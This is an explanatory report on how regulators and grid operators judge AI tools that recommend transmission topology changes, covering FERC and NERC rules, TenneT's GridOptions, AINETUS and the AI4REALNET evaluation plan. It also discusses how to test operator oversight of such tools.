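FERC's *Grid Resilience in Regional Transmission Organizations and Independent System Operators* (2021) ended the commission's grid resilience proceeding on 18 February, the same week that extreme cold caused widespread blackouts in Texas. A majority of commissioners decided against any general action, arguing that wildfires, hurricanes and cold weather require different solutions in different regions.

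Commissioner Neil Chatterjee dissented, pointing out that such threats cross regional boundaries. He wanted a common definition so that FERC could compare the regions' assessments. Two of the commissioners who voted to end the proceeding wrote that their decision was purely procedural and that they shared the sentiments in the dissent. Another, James Danly, agreed with the result but wrote that most of the issues had not been addressed.

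A developer can therefore use FERC's wording to describe what an agent should achieve, but cannot claim compliance with it because it is not an enforceable test.

TOP-001-6 has enforceable rules on how long the grid may stay outside certain limits, but these cover only part of resilience. They don't restrict how much supply the grid may lose in a storm or set a deadline for restoring it to customers.

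### Regulators and AI in the control room

TOP-001-6, Article 18 and FERC's 2021 order do not define robustness or resilience for a learned agent. ENTSO-E's definition of resilience, taken from CIGRE, describes power systems. Calling an agent "robust under NERC standards" or "resilient as defined by ENTSO-E" therefore confuses the agent with the grid. The operator has to write its own definition, using the grid rules to set the limits and tests to measure how the agent affects the grid's ability to stay within them.

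FERC has addressed AI as a consumer of electricity. Patel (2026), in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, reports that in July 2026 FERC directed NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and other computing loads. These standards do not cover software that recommends switching actions, but they may change the disturbances that an agent has to handle, since the sudden disconnection of a large load alters flows across the grid.

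A state-level audit in New York of how utilities use AI cited a risk in their "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. An operator can test for dependency. If staff have relied on an agent for six months, the operator can give them simulated overloads to handle without it and compare their results with those from before it was introduced. Worse results would mean that staff had become less able to manage without the agent, even if the agent had not changed.

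A working group that CIGRE established in early 2022 finished a technical brochure on AI in grid operation in mid-2024. The brochure, written for system operators, describes how machine learning could help with problems such as data overload, unfamiliar operating conditions and the mental load on control-room staff. CIGRE is a professional association and cannot impose requirements.

### TenneT's GridOptions

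The Dutch grid operator TenneT has developed a tool that recommends topology changes for the following day. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. New solar parks have brought unfamiliar power flows to the area. Operators already analyse grid security the evening before, so they can wait about an hour for the tool's results.

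GridOptions, which is not a learned agent, calculates the power flows for every topology it considers at every time step of the next day, both for the intact grid and for single outages. It uses DC load flow, a fast approximation that leaves out voltage differences and losses.

This exhaustive search is feasible because the tool allows no more than three open busbar couplers at a time. A busbar coupler is the switch that joins two busbars, so opening it splits a substation. If each of the nine substations could be split in ten ways, there would be 87,691 topologies with at most three substations split, compared with about 2.4 billion without that limit. TenneT's designers also exclude any topology in which a single outage would cut off part of the grid.

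The tool then narrows down the results:

1. It keeps topologies that stay within limits, with a preference for those that do so for many consecutive hours.
2. It searches for the best sequence of topologies over the day. Each sequence has a cost that combines line loadings with the amount and complexity of switching. The tool repeats the search with many different weights, because the sequence with the lowest loadings may need a lot of switching.
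3. It groups similar sequences and selects 20 to 30 different ones.
4. It recalculates the flows for these with the full AC equations, which include voltage, again both for the intact grid and after contingencies. This stage uses the same commercial software that TenneT uses in its operations.

The operator compares the results in a table and makes the final choice, possibly using information the tool did not have. A row shows the highest line loading at each time of day, how many substations have to change and how many couplers are open. Operators prefer to keep every coupler closed if the grid allows it.

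TenneT's requirements amount to a standard of evidence for each recommendation. The tool has to use TenneT's own grid models and forecasts as input, and its results have to come from the operational simulator. It also has to include busbar outages among the contingencies and compare its strategies with those that operators already know. Viebahn and colleagues report a significant improvement over the operators' known strategies and over leaving the topology unchanged.

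This evidence concerns individual strategies rather than the tool's reliability over many years. The operator doesn't have to trust the search method, because the AC calculation checks its output each evening. A learned agent could supply candidate strategies to the same process. If it performed badly on an unfamiliar topology, the check would reject its unsafe proposals, and the operator would mainly miss savings on redispatch.

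The final check can reject a bad strategy but can't recover a good one that an earlier stage discarded, for example because the DC approximation overestimated the flow on one line. The check also covers only the conditions forecast for the day. If two lines fail the next afternoon, or solar output is far above the forecast, nobody has verified the chosen strategy for those conditions. A real-time agent would be useful in this situation, but there would be only minutes for the checks that TenneT does overnight.

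### Other tools for changing the topology

Operators elsewhere use a similar division of work. Elia Group, which owns grid operators in Belgium and Germany, has published the engine behind its ToOp tool. It searches for line switching and busbar changes with DC calculations, validates the results with AC calculations and proposes strategies to operators. The operators decide, and the evidence for each proposal is again a calculation.

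*InnOpTEM* tested several optimisation methods in a simulation environment at the German grid operator Amprion, using historical data from 2022 and 2025. The methods showed potential to reduce redispatch, but operators would still have to verify the results extensively, checking for busbar faults, short-circuit currents and power that shifts into lower-voltage grids.

These checks matter for learned agents too. A short circuit sends a very large current through a substation, and the size of that current depends on how the equipment is connected. A topology can therefore relieve every overloaded line and still be unacceptable because a breaker might not be able to interrupt the fault current. Grid2Op survival rates don't measure this. *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026) uses interviews with experts from European grid operators to list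 such constraints, including N-1 security, voltage stability and whether the switching is practical.

In a benchmarking report, NESO, the British system operator, found no available method that handled thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale across many scenarios. A few transmission operators were in early, promising stages of using machine learning. Most development was for planning within the day or a day ahead, usually with a support team that ran the simulations and advised the control room.

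An agent that completes 99% of days in a test that checks only thermal limits has solved one of the three problems that NESO considers. An operator would need separate evidence about voltage and stability before accepting the agent's actions, or would have to leave those checks to other software.

### AINETUS and the AI4REALNET evaluation plan

AINETUS, the open-source assistant from the AI4REALNET project, includes learned agents. It mainly supports real-time operation by recommending topology changes and redispatch, and RTE and TenneT contribute to it. LF Energy, the open-source foundation that hosts it, describes it as tools that extend operators' judgement rather than replace it, with explanations and uncertainty estimates to help them evaluate recommendations. The operator approves the action because humans remain accountable.

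The project is at the foundation's "sandbox" stage. Its components have been tested within the research project, and Bessa planned to integrate them in April 2026 on a virtual machine at RTE. Developers can use such a machine to test whether the components work together, but connecting an assistant to a control room is a separate step.

According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, AINETUS grew out of two use cases. In the first, the assistant uses control-room data to identify and manage congestion. The second covers the move from simulation to real operation, including how the assistant should alert the operator when limited data prevents full autonomy. An agent that recognises this situation can hand over control before it makes a mistake, but the operator then has the same incomplete data. A handover test should therefore give the operator only the information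 that would be available in real operation.

Validation in Grid2Op is the suggested evidence before deployment. This is weaker than TenneT's requirements for GridOptions, which involve its own grid model and operational software.

An operator could close part of this gap by running the agent on live data without letting it act. Each time a line approached its limit, engineers would check the agent's recommendation with the full AC and contingency calculations. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of its recommendations are acceptable, the operator would need 59 independent cases without a failure, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%. With ten such cases a month, this would take about six months. The trial would provide little evidence about rare outages, so the operator would still need to simulate them.

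AI4REALNET's evaluation plan is broader than the robustness tests by Tjhay and colleagues. Its 62 indicators and 12 scenarios cover railways and air traffic as well as power grids, so only some of them apply to a grid agent. According to CORDIS, the plan includes simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures, and measures of operators' trust, workload and experience. It must also assess the best balance between people and AI, which depends on how operators respond as well as on the agent's choices.

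The project's report for the year to September 2025 contains no scores for these 62 indicators, so their existence is not evidence that any particular agent is robust. In the report, an imitation-learning agent did better than baselines that used deep reinforcement learning, but this comparison does not show whether any of the agents would meet a pass mark.

CORDIS lists a 2025 study of the user experience of an AI tool for congestion management among the project's publications. A good user experience may make operators more willing to accept recommendations, which helps only if the recommendations are good. A trial can test whether operators reject bad recommendations by including some that are known to be harmful. If operators accept 19 of 20 good recommendations and 10 of 20 harmful ones, their approval is a weak safeguard, even though they agree with the agent most of the time.

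### Projects in the United States

Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US energy department's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations, speed up studies of new connections and assist operators in real time.

NREL's *Control Room of the Future* describes a virtual operator assistant that a US national laboratory is developing. The assistant builds on a simulator of the whole western North American grid that can reproduce extreme events, the dependence of power plants on natural gas, and changes too fast for Grid2Op's five-minute steps. An agent tested there would face some of the voltage and stability problems that the simulator handles in the usual benchmarks, but the assistant's results would still be evidence from simulation.

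ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the grid operator for most of Texas, likewise presents machine learning as a source of real-time insights and recommendations. Operators make the decisions, and the insights and recommendations are expected to help them decide faster and with better information. For an agent in this role, the most relevant test result is how much better the same operators perform with its advice than without it.

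PJM thinks AI could play a major role, but as a tool for its operators and planners. In October 2026, after a meeting on applying AI to its work, its chief strategy officer wrote that PJM was not talking about autonomous operation and that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) lists uses such as planning outages, improving forecasts, assessing the condition of transformers and training operators. PJM already uses a tool called HyperQ to review applications from new power plants, including proof that a developer controls the proposed site. A mistake in that review can delay a connection, but staff have time to find it before it affects the flow on any line.
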